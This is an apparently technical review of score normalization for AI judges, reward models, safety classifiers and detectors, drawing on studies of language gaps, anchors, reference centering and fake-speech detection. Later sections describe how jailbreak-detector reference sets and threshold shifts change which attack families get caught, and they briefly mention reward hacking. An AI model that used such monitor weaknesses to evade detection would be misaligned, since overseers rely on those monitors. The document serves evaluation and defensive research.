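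A class-pure cohort comes closest to meeting the condition, since harmless items all have little or no harm. But a hospital's harmless cohort may still be closer than a cooking site's to the boundary of what the classifier should flag, because harmless questions from hospital staff may concern overdoses and poisons.

Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to correct differences in the scale a. If noise is small, the cohort's standard deviation is a times the spread of true quality, so the division removes a as long as this spread is the same in every context. A cohort of equally harmless items has no spread in harm, so its standard deviation measures only noise. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 to the score of a harmful request in English but only 0.4 in Thai. The harmless cohorts could have identical scores in the two languages, so normalization would not correct the difference.

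Human ratings of answers can help show how much of the variation between contexts is real. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treated each prompt as a context and measured the share of variance that lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a collection of answers rated by people, the share was 34% to 64% for the scores of six reward models and practically zero for the human ratings, so subtracting each prompt's mean score would remove little that the raters recognized as quality. On the earlier HelpSteer collection, the share was 26% for the human ratings, so the same subtraction would also remove real differences, and it did lower the quality of the answers that the reward models selected. The two collections differ in their raters and in the sources of their answers, so a developer can't assume that a new set of prompts will behave like either.

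### A judge that averages 7.0 in English and 5.5 in Swahili

Suppose a company uses an AI judge to rate its chatbot's answers from 1 to 10, and the ratings average 7.0 in English and 5.5 in Swahili. Normalizing by language and expressing the result on the English scale adds 1.5 to every Swahili rating.

| | The judge is harsh in Swahili | The Swahili answers are worse |
|---|---|---|
| True average, English | 7.0 | 7.0 |
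| True average, Swahili | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Judge's offset in Swahili | −1.5 | 0 |
| Judge's average, Swahili | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average after normalization, Swahili | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Error after normalization | 0 | 1.5 too high |

Normalization corrects for a judge that is harsher on Swahili answers, but it also hides the difference when those answers are worse. Suppose they are worse, and the company sends out only answers rated 6 or higher. Normalization raises a Swahili answer's score from 5.0 to 6.5, so the answer goes out. Swahili speakers then receive answers that the company would have withheld from English speakers, while its reports show equal quality in both languages.

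The judge's ratings are the same in both cases. A mixture would also produce these ratings, such as a judge that is 0.5 points too harsh and answers that are 1.0 point worse. A million more Swahili ratings would give a more precise estimate of the 1.5-point gap, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from the judge and how much from the answers.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general version of this for judges that output the probability that an answer is correct. Without assumptions about the labels in a new context, any procedure that uses only unlabelled items from it can have a calibration error of at least 1/4.

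The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose the procedure cannot distinguish between items in the new context, and all of them receive the same score. In one world 25% of the answers are correct, and in the other 75% are. The procedure receives the same data in both worlds, so it must output the same probability, q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The worst-case error is smallest at q = 1/2, where the error is exactly 1/4 in both worlds. If the worlds had 0% and 100% correct answers, the same argument would raise the bound to 1/2.

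Another of their results applies to methods that give every context the same average score. Calibration error is at least the difference between the average predicted probability and the true share of correct answers, because it is an average of absolute gaps, which can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap. If normalization sets the average probability to 0.70 in both languages and only 55% of the Swahili answers are correct, the calibration error in Swahili is at least 0.15.

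Speaker verification is consistent with the theorem because its cohort is known to contain only one class, and the theorem does not assume such knowledge. A cohort of Swahili prompts known to be harmless provides the same kind of knowledge, but only about harmless items. Afrin and Shihab also show that reweighting old labelled items gives an exact estimate of the average error in the new context if identical items are equally likely to be correct in both contexts and every kind of item in the new context also occurs in the old one. Labelled data that contain no Swahili fail the second condition.

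### Anchor items and test equating

Exam boards have long faced the same ambiguity. If this year's essays get lower marks than last year's, the students may be weaker or the markers harsher. Boards address this by equating, which means placing scores from different versions of a test on one scale. This requires something that links the versions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the link is usually a set of anchors, which are questions or test-takers that appear in more than one version.

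For essays, old answers can serve as the common items. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) describes how the markers of a later exam rescore a sample of papers from the earlier one. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) calls this "trend scoring" and describes it as common. Suppose essays averaged 6.0 last year and average 5.5 this year, and this year's markers give last year's essays an average of 5.7. The old essays have not changed, so 0.3 of the 0.5-point drop comes from harsher marking and the other 0.2 from weaker essays.

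The alternative is to make sure the two groups of students are equally able, for example by assigning test versions at random. *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) found similar levels of error with equivalent groups and with rescored anchors. Cohort normalization on unlabelled traffic resembles the equivalent-groups method, but it lacks the random assignment that makes the groups equivalent, since users aren't assigned to languages at random.

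Psychometricians often estimate harshness with a many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to AI judges that rate summaries on several dimensions from 1 to 5:

log [P(rating = c + 1) / P(rating = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from rating c to the next one. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a model from the same family to hate speech and places comments, survey questions and raters on one scale.

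The model can separate severity from quality when several raters score the same summaries, but not when one judge scores two languages with no items in common. If we add a term for the judge's severity in Swahili, raising both that term and the quality of every Swahili answer by 1 leaves all predicted ratings unchanged.

The company could use translated answers to separate the judge's harshness toward Swahili from differences in answer quality. If it had 100 English answers translated into Swahili and their average score fell from 7.0 to 5.8, it could attribute 1.2 points of the original gap to harshness and the other 0.3 to worse answers. This assumes that translation preserves quality and that the judge treats translations like text originally written in Swahili. Human ratings of the original answers in both languages would avoid these assumptions, but the raters would have to apply the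 same standard in both.

### Anchors for AI judges

Several groups applied this idea to AI judges in 2026. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, selected 32 recorded conversations whose participants had reported how well they went. A new judge scores these 32, and the researchers then convert all its scores with

calibrated score = human mean + human SD × (score − judge's mean) / judge's SD.

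This is the Z-norm formula, placed on the human scale. Unlike in ordinary Z-norm, people have rated the cohort, so its real average quality is known and the formula adds it back. On a new collection of conversations, mostly between people and AI systems, the average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But the scores did not become much more informative about the conversations, and the judgments were still poor. Most judges were no better at picking the more successful of two conversations than a rule that always picked the shorter one. That rule was right in 65% of cases, while human raters agreed with each other in 84%.

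The simplest correction subtracts one constant per judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. Subtracting each judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays lowered the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. Also adjusting the spread of the scores lowered it to 154, but that further drop could be due to chance. The remaining error is large because the judges also disagree with people about which essays are better. Harshness also sometimes varied with essay quality. On two of four sets of English essays, every judge was harsher on better essays, while on another set judges tended to be harsher on worse ones.

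Quantile matching, which psychometricians call equipercentile equating, can follow such changes. It converts the score at, say, the 30th percentile of a judge's scores into the score at the 30th percentile of the human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found that it worked best overall on five datasets with five-point ratings. In Sunkavalli's study, it had an error of 178 points and did worse than subtracting a constant. A likely reason is that the essay scale has many more possible scores, so 100 anchors leave few essays for estimating each part of the conversion.

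Anchors can also help distinguish changes in the judge from changes in what it judges. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixes a fixed set of human-rated anchors into the items a judge regularly scores. Scores on new items fall if either the product gets worse or the judge gets harsher, but scores on the anchors fall only if the judge gets harsher. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It can detect only changes that affect the anchors, so English anchors would not show that an update had made the judge harsher in Swahili.

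The choice of anchors matters because an error in them affects every score. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding test questions that are unfairly hard for one group, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide such questions and make fair ones look unfair. In the Swahili example, suppose the true harshness is 1.2 points, but poor translation lowers the scores of half the anchors by a further 1 point each. The company would then estimate the harshness at 1.7 points and raise every Swahili rating by 0.5 points too much.

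Anchors can mislead even when undamaged. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three judges on machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the anchors, half of which the researchers had chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals it was only 0.11 harsher, a difference that could be due to chance.

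Zhang and Yang also distinguish a changed offset from two problems that rescaling cannot fix. A new judge may weight soundness and novelty differently, which reverses the ranking of some pairs of proposals. Or it may fail to distinguish between proposals, as Mistral Small 3.2 did when it gave 93% of them the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

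## Does normalizing against reference answers improve AI judges and reward models?

Subtracting the average score of a prompt's reference answers never changes the ranking of answers to that prompt, but it does affect how they compare with answers to other prompts. In the most direct test so far, the subtraction made selection across prompts worse for all six main reward models and both commercial AI judges. Normalization within each prompt works well in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from differences between its own answers to the same prompt.

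### The offset that training on pairs leaves free

Normalization looks most promising for reward models that learn from pairs of answers, because their training, as noted earlier, does not fix the overall level of a prompt's scores. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, give the usual training loss, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it is

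loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If we add an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt, it cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

More pairs cannot settle the offset, and a benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt cannot detect it.

Ratings can settle it. Suppose a reward model learns to predict people's ratings of several answers to one prompt, with an error e for each answer and a mean error ē. The average squared error splits into two parts:

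average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē².

An offset leaves the first part unchanged but affects the second, so training pulls the prompt's mean reward toward its mean rating.

### Selecting the best answers from many prompts

A developer who filters training data has to compare answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of filtering on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, the researchers kept the 30% of answers (454 of 1,512) with the highest raw scores. The mean human rating of the kept answers ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across the models. Random selection would give 2.83, and selection by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73.

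The researchers then applied reference centering, with twelve reference answers per prompt, and selected again.

| Reward model | Learned from | Selected answers replaced | Mean rating of answers added | Mean rating of answers removed | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
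| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

Centering removed about three quarters of Skywork-Reward-V2's advantage over random selection and about a seventh of DPA's. Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively. The losses for the six reward models persisted whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the answers.

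Centering would have this effect even if the judge were perfect. Suppose an easy prompt has answers rated 4, 4, 3 and 3 and reference answers that average 3.5, while a hard prompt has answers rated 2, 1, 1 and 0 and reference answers that average 1. A developer who keeps the two answers with the highest raw scores keeps both 4s. After centering, the hard prompt's best answer scores +1 and each 4 scores +0.5, so the developer keeps the 2 and only one of the 4s.

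The exchanges on HelpSteer followed this pattern. After centering, the 454 selected answers included 29 to 102 fewer from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

Most of the remaining error was in comparisons between prompts, which centering is meant to improve. Keeping each reward model's rankings within prompts but filling the 454 places from the best possible mix of prompts would have raised the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting all the rankings within prompts as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06.

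With centering, the models trained on pairs lost an average of 0.25 points, and those trained on ratings lost 0.11. If the free offsets of the models trained on pairs were mostly random error, those models should have benefited most from centering. Three models of each kind are too few to show that the training method caused the difference, but the scores of all six contained real information about prompts. Across prompts, a model's mean score for half of the answers correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 with the mean human rating of the other half. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38 with each other.

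### Other references and other measures of quality

Six of the twelve reference answers came from Qwen3-1.7B and six from Llama-3.2-3B, and they were typically more than twice as long as the answers being tested. Using only the six Qwen references increased the loss by 0.03 to 0.09 points. Six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, reduced the loss, to as little as 0.02 points for DPA, which could be due to chance. No set of references made selection better than it was with raw scores.

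Subtracting only part of the reference mean didn't help either. The researchers used half of the prompts to choose what fraction to subtract, in steps of a tenth, and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth. They also used human ratings to fit separate weights for the centered score and the reference mean. This changed the mean rating by −0.01 to +0.02 points compared with raw scores.

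Centering also tended to hurt on two other measures. One was how much of a news article's important content a summary covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selection got worse for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.05, though one of these drops could be due to chance. The sixth model's result hardly changed.

The other measure was whether an answer followed instructions a program can check, such as a word limit. For all six models, the share of selected answers that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. Inconsistent human raters cannot explain this result, because a program applies the same standard to every prompt. All six candidate answers complied on 218 of the 541 prompts, and none did on 54. So for half of the prompts, knowing the prompt was enough to know whether an answer complied, and centering discards that kind of information.

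It is less clear how much these losses matter for a model trained on the selected data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small language models on raw-filtered and centered-filtered data, they found no difference between the results. However, the AI judges they used often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, so the judges could easily have missed a difference.

### Training on the correct averages

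A developer can teach a reward model the correct mean score for each prompt, instead of removing the prompt's mean from a finished model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. One version learned each prompt's correct mean rating, another learned mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The table shows averages over five training runs, on 1,123 new prompts.

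| Parameters | Target for the prompt's mean | Pairs within prompts in the right order | Mean rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version that was best at ranking answers within a prompt selected worse answers than the version with correct means. A developer who chose between them using a standard pairwise benchmark would pick the wrong one for filtering.

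In a separate experiment with training data from HelpSteer2, learning correct means improved the selected answers by 0.18 points over Bradley–Terry training.

### How much of the variation between prompts is quality?

The raw scores' success on HelpSteer does not mean they are reliable elsewhere. On HelpSteer2, the reward models' scores varied widely between prompts while the human ratings hardly did, so much of the models' variation did not reflect quality as the raters judged it. The two Claude judges were no better, with about half of the variance in their scores lying between prompts. Even on HelpSteer, differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in 18 models' scores, compared with 26% for human ratings.

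Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap on HelpSteer, where one person rated each answer. Correcting for it would put the human share between 32% and 55%. The same correction leaves the HelpSteer2 share near zero. But HelpSteer2's raters scored the answers to each prompt one after another and may have rated them relative to each other, which would hide real differences between prompts.

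Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for the source of the extra variation by replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction and scoring the same answers again. The scores still clustered by original prompt, so much of the clustering must come from features that answers to the same prompt share. Answer length explained little of it. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful variation, which tracks human ratings, therefore seems to depend on the reward model having the actual prompt. Subtracting a reference mean removes this variation along with the useless kind.

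### Where normalizing within a prompt works

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use the known solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability of an answer y is

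p(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels. Here an offset carries no information worth keeping, and subtracting an average can make training steadier.

Their 2024 method goes further than subtraction by turning each reward into a percentile. For each training prompt, the starting model generates 100 reference answers, and an answer's new reward is the share of them it beats, with ties counting half. This preserves the order of the answers and also removes differences in scale between prompts. With 95% confidence, 100 references estimate every percentile to within 0.14, while 12 would guarantee only 0.39.

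Balashankar and colleagues measured how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's answer to the same prompt, with a larger language model as the judge. They also tested a setup in which both models generate four answers and submit the best. There, their method further transformed the percentiles to suit best-of-four selection, and it improved the win rate over the best existing methods by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. A percentile reward suits the win rate because the win rate compares answers only within a prompt. Percentiles are unsuitable for filtering because the starting model's median answer scores 0.5 on every prompt, whether its answers to that prompt are excellent or useless.

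A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), normalizes with answers that the model generates during training:

normalized reward = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

This is Z-norm with the model's own answers as the cohort. The subtraction is harmless for the reason above, but the division changes how much each prompt matters. Dividing a prompt's rewards by 0.1 has the same effect in the formula for p(y | x) as making β ten times smaller for that prompt. If the answers in a group differ only trivially, normalization can magnify those differences. Balashankar and colleagues found their percentile method performed about as well as GRPO, without needing extra answers during training.

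Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without giving better answers. They learn an offset associated with the prompt's template and subtract it from the reward before using the reward to train the language model. This could suit training for the same reason, but even if the correction works there, the offset might still be useful for filtering.

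### Corrections that use human judgments

Correcting scores separately for each prompt leaves some errors in place. Zhu and colleagues found that reward models overrate answers from particular language models, which changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt. They add an offset to the overrated model's scores so that its average win rate matches the rate implied by human votes on a public ranking site, and then retrain the reward model on the corrected comparisons. For one reward model, this raised accuracy on a test of chat answers from 68.7% to 73.9%. Reference centering could not have produced this gain, because it shifts the scores of both answers in a comparison equally.

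Yamamoto and Kuroki also correct rankings within a prompt. They use human ratings to learn how to adjust a judge's score based on how the judge responds to changed instructions. On news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.71 for a judge called Jev and from 0.69 to 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On stories, it rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for Jev and from 0.46 to 0.55 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gains on four other benchmarks were at most 1.6 percentage points and could be due to chance.

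Each correction for the summaries used human ratings of 16 summaries for each of about 80 articles. Instructions about style worked as well as instructions about the raters' own criteria. But Yamamoto and Kuroki centered the scores within each article or story prompt and measured only the rankings within each one, so their results do not show whether scores became more comparable across articles or prompts.

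Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, aim directly at scores that mean the same for every prompt. They start from real chatbot conversations and have a language model infer from a user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model learns the probability that satisfaction exceeds each of the first three levels, and

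reward = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.7. All prompts share the same scale, so no prompt has its own arbitrary offset. On 948 new answers pooled across prompts, the reward model separated positive from negative reactions better than models trained on pairs. That test favoured the model because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as its training labels. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the six other reward models, and that centering lowered this mean by 0.17 points.

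User satisfaction can also be a poor standard because users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that reflected such reactions, out of about 186,000. In test cases where refusing was right, a smaller version of their reward model preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the correction and 90.4% with it. However, the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer from 97% to 72%.

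### Matching the method to the use

Reference centering doesn't help a developer pick the best of several answers to one prompt. It subtracts the same offset from every answer's score, so the winner doesn't change and the twelve extra answers serve no purpose. It also doesn't help when comparing two chatbots' average scores on identical prompts, because the offsets cancel.

On present evidence, raw scores are the better default for filtering across prompts, and a reward model that has learned correct mean ratings is better still. It makes sense to test candidate models on the filtering task itself, because among nine reward models, the one that scored best on a standard pairwise benchmark did not select the most helpful answers.

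Applying one fixed threshold is harder, because the share of answers that pass can change for two different reasons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds on half of the HelpSteer prompts so that 30% of answers passed. On the other half, 26% to 35% passed. With the same thresholds, 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 answers passed for five of the six reward models.

For URM, 57% to 60% of the HelpSteer2 answers passed, and their mean rating was slightly higher than that of the answers that had passed on HelpSteer. The threshold still worked, and more answers passed because more were good. For DPA, 54% to 57% passed, but the share of passing answers rated below 2 rose from at most 1.7% to at least 8%. DPA therefore needed a stricter threshold, but adjusting URM's scores until 30% passed again would have rejected many good answers. The pass rates were nearly the same for both models, so only the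 human ratings distinguished the two cases.

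## Does normalizing against reference data improve safety classifiers and other detectors?

In the closest direct test, one version of AS-norm made a fake-speech detector worse than guessing, and another changed almost nothing. Normalization did help detectors that identify faulty machines by comparing each sound with recordings of working machines. For text, subtracting each language's average score made four reward models' decisions more even across 23 languages. However, that test used translations of identical content, which is the most favourable case.

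### Seven corrections for a fake-speech detector

Zhou and Wang tested whether a developer can adapt a fake-speech detector to new recordings without retraining it. They used the In-the-Wild collection, which contains 31,779 recordings, 63% of them genuine. Their detector still ranked these recordings fairly well, but it rejected most of the genuine speech when it used the threshold from its original collection.

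They tried seven corrections that need no labels from the new collection. For each one, they also applied the correction to the home recordings and reset the threshold on those recordings.

| Correction | EER | Genuine speech rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Z-norm with the whole collection's mean and spread | 11.2% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Slope and offset fitted to extreme scores | 11.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% |
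| Matching average embeddings | 11.2% | 93.2% | 0.1% |
| Matching embeddings' averages and covariances | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| Updating the network's internal averages | 11.2% | 78.3% | 0.3% |
| AS-norm, unlabelled recordings from In-the-Wild | 60.2% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| AS-norm, genuine speech from the home collection | 12.1% | 76.1% | 1.2% |

The first three corrections cannot change the EER, because each applies the same increasing function to every score. One of them, matching average embeddings, adds the same vector d to every embedding. Because the detector's last layer is linear with weights w, this changes every score by the same amount, w·d.

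Z-norm and matching the average embeddings made the threshold problem worse. Only about 10% of the home recordings were genuine, so In-the-Wild should have a higher average score. Removing that difference pushed genuine speech further below the threshold.

### Why both versions of AS-norm failed

Like many safety classifiers, a fake-speech detector scores one item at a time, so Zhou and Wang had to adapt AS-norm. For each recording, they found the 100 cohort recordings with the most similar embeddings and normalized the recording's score using the mean and standard deviation of those cohort recordings' own scores.

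The unlabelled cohort failed because it contained both classes. The embeddings come from a network trained to separate genuine from fake speech, so a fake's nearest neighbours are mostly other fakes. Suppose a fake scores −3 and its neighbours average −3.5, while a genuine recording scores 4 and its neighbours average 4.5. With a standard deviation of 1 in both groups of neighbours, the fake's normalized score is 0.5 and the genuine recording's is −0.5. Normalization therefore rates the fake as more genuine than the real recording, although the raw scores had correctly separated them by 7 points.

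An EER of 60.2% is worse than the 50% that random scores would give. Enlarging the neighbourhood to 1,000 recordings lowered the EER only to 59.3%. In-the-Wild contains 11,816 fakes, so even 1,000 neighbours can nearly all be fakes.

By contrast, the mean and standard deviation of the cohort of genuine speech from home hardly varied from one test recording to the next, so AS-norm rescaled all scores in nearly the same way and barely changed their order. With 100 neighbours, the remaining variation slightly harmed the ranking. With 300 and 1,000 neighbours, the EER returned to 11.3% and 11.2%.

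None of the seven corrections used speech from the new collection that was known to be genuine, which would be the counterpart of a cohort of harmless prompts in a new language. Such recordings could have helped a lot in setting the threshold, because a sample of genuine speech is enough to find the threshold that rejects only 11.2% of genuine speech.

A mixed cohort may also fail for text, even though harmful requests are much rarer than fakes were in In-the-Wild. AS-norm uses only the nearest cohort items, and if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a cohort of a million requests contains about 1,000 harmful ones. The 100 nearest neighbours of a harmful request about explosives could include many other harmful requests on the same topic. How often this happens depends on the embeddings, and nobody appears to have measured it for a safety classifier.

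### A correction that depended on class balance

The best correction on In-the-Wild treated the top quarter of scores as genuine speech and the bottom quarter as fake, and fitted a slope and offset to separate them. It reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%.

On a second collection, in which 96% of recordings were fake, the same correction accepted every recording, genuine or fake, raising the average error from 17.1% to 50%. The method had treated the top quarter, 7,648 recordings, as genuine, but the whole collection had only 1,149 genuine recordings, so at least 85% of that quarter was fake.

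The fitting method adds to the problem. The top and bottom quarters never overlap, so any dividing line in the gap between them separates them perfectly, and its final position depends on when the fitting stops. When Zhou and Wang ran the fitting to convergence, the average error was 25.2% on In-the-Wild and 17.4% on the second collection. The second figure is no longer very high, but it is still slightly worse than doing nothing.

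Matching averages and covariances did the reverse, helping on the second collection (17.1% to 15.5%) and hurting on In-the-Wild. A developer who tested on only one collection would have picked a correction that made results worse on the other. The audit covers a single detector, and the second collection was a small part of a larger benchmark, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere.

### Where a reference set of normal examples helps

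*Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for systems that detect faulty factory machines by sound. These systems learn only from recordings of normal operation. In a typical dataset, each machine has 990 normal recordings from its original conditions and 10 from new conditions, such as different background noise. A new recording's score is its distance d from the nearest normal recording.

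With only 10 recordings from the new conditions, even a normal sound may be far from all of them, so it gets a high score. The researchers correct for this by dividing the distance from each reference recording y by the distances between y and its own K nearest neighbours, y₁ to y_K:

normalized score = smallest value over y of d(x, y) / [d(y, y₁) + … + d(y, y_K)].

Suppose K is 1 and a new sound lies 0.06 from a reference recording. If that recording's own neighbour is 0.02 away, the ratio is 3, so the sound is unusual for that part of the collection. If the neighbour is 0.10 away, the ratio is 0.6 and the sound looks normal. The method improved several kinds of detector on several datasets and did slightly better than standardizing the scores of each domain separately. It also doesn't require knowing which conditions a recording comes from.

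Unlike both of Zhou and Wang's cohorts, this reference set contains only normal examples, including some from the new conditions. In *Renormaly* (2026), six image defect detectors each gained 12 to 18 points of AUROC on one benchmark when given four verified normal images from the new conditions.

The method suits machines because a sound unlike any normal sound probably indicates a fault. But a harmless chatbot request can be unlike anything in a harmless cohort because it concerns an obscure hobby or uses new slang. A text monitor that relied on distance from known harmless requests would flag such a request, and it might miss a harmful request whose ordinary wording places it close to harmless ones.

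### Changing a detector's reference prompts

The jailbreak detector MTK uses reference data more directly, comparing each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts inside a language model. At each layer, it sorts the 1,600 references by distance from the new prompt and computes the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones. If k is 3 and the nearest harmless references rank first, third and sixth, the average is about 3.3. MTK then flags prompts whose ranks across layers form a pattern that is unusual for harmless prompts.

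In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts resembling one family of jailbreaks, the attacks described earlier that add a string of text. None of the new references appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on real users' prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected, averaged over three versions of each reference set.

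| Language model | Targeted family: original | Ordinary replacements | Attack-like replacements | Other 11 families: original | Ordinary replacements | Attack-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

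On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the attack-like references raised detection of the targeted family from almost none to all, but lowered detection of the other families by 6 to 7 points. On Mistral, they did not improve detection of the targeted family, and detection of the others collapsed. Two further versions of the attack-like prompts lowered it to 12.0% and 13.8%. From the start, the targeted attacks on Mistral had more malicious references near them than harmless prompts did, while on the other three models they had fewer.

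Random changes to the references also mattered. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new random sets of references, detection of the targeted family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Overall AUROC stayed fairly stable across draws, so a developer could not have detected the problem from it. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for the targeted family rose with how many of three badly formatted prompts were in the malicious set (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws). The replacement experiment is stronger evidence, because the variation between random sets was not always larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

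MTK uses ranks instead of a mean and standard deviation, and its references include malicious prompts, so it is not cohort normalization. A plain cohort mean should be less sensitive to changes in the references. Replacing an eighth of a harmless cohort with prompts that score 0.4 higher raises its mean by only 0.05. That shift could still matter if many attacks score just above the threshold. AS-norm could change more because it uses only the nearest references. A developer who edits a cohort should therefore measure detection again for each kind of attack, even if the false-positive rate has not changed.

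### A wrong threshold or a wrong ranking

A classifier can fail in a new context because its scores have shifted, or because it no longer scores harmful items above harmless ones. Moving the threshold can fix only the first problem.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found both problems in the same detectors. They trained linear probes to recognise unsafe combinations of image and text, such as a photograph of spoiled food with a question about how to serve a dish, using signals inside two models that read both. They trained the probes on one benchmark and tested them on another, in both directions and at four depths in each model.

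Thresholds meant to give a 5% false-positive rate gave 1.7% to 13.6% in one direction and 55.0% to 79.5% in the other. Resetting them with harmless items from the new benchmark brought every rate to between 4.2% and 5.1%, but this was guaranteed because the researchers measured the rate on the same items they had used to set the threshold. With the reset thresholds, the probes caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe items on average, compared with the 5% a random score would catch. Even a threshold chosen with the correct labels raised detection to at most 14.8%, and the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67.

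For comparison, probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%. The upper end is inflated because many test items shared a photograph with a training item. In a separate test on unseen photographs, these probes caught 30% to 41%, still at least twice what the transferred probes caught.

A developer with only harmless examples from the new context can't tell these cases apart, because resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate in both. This is a practical reason to follow *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which recommends treating a fix for one community's false positives as unfinished until someone has measured how it affects that community's protection.

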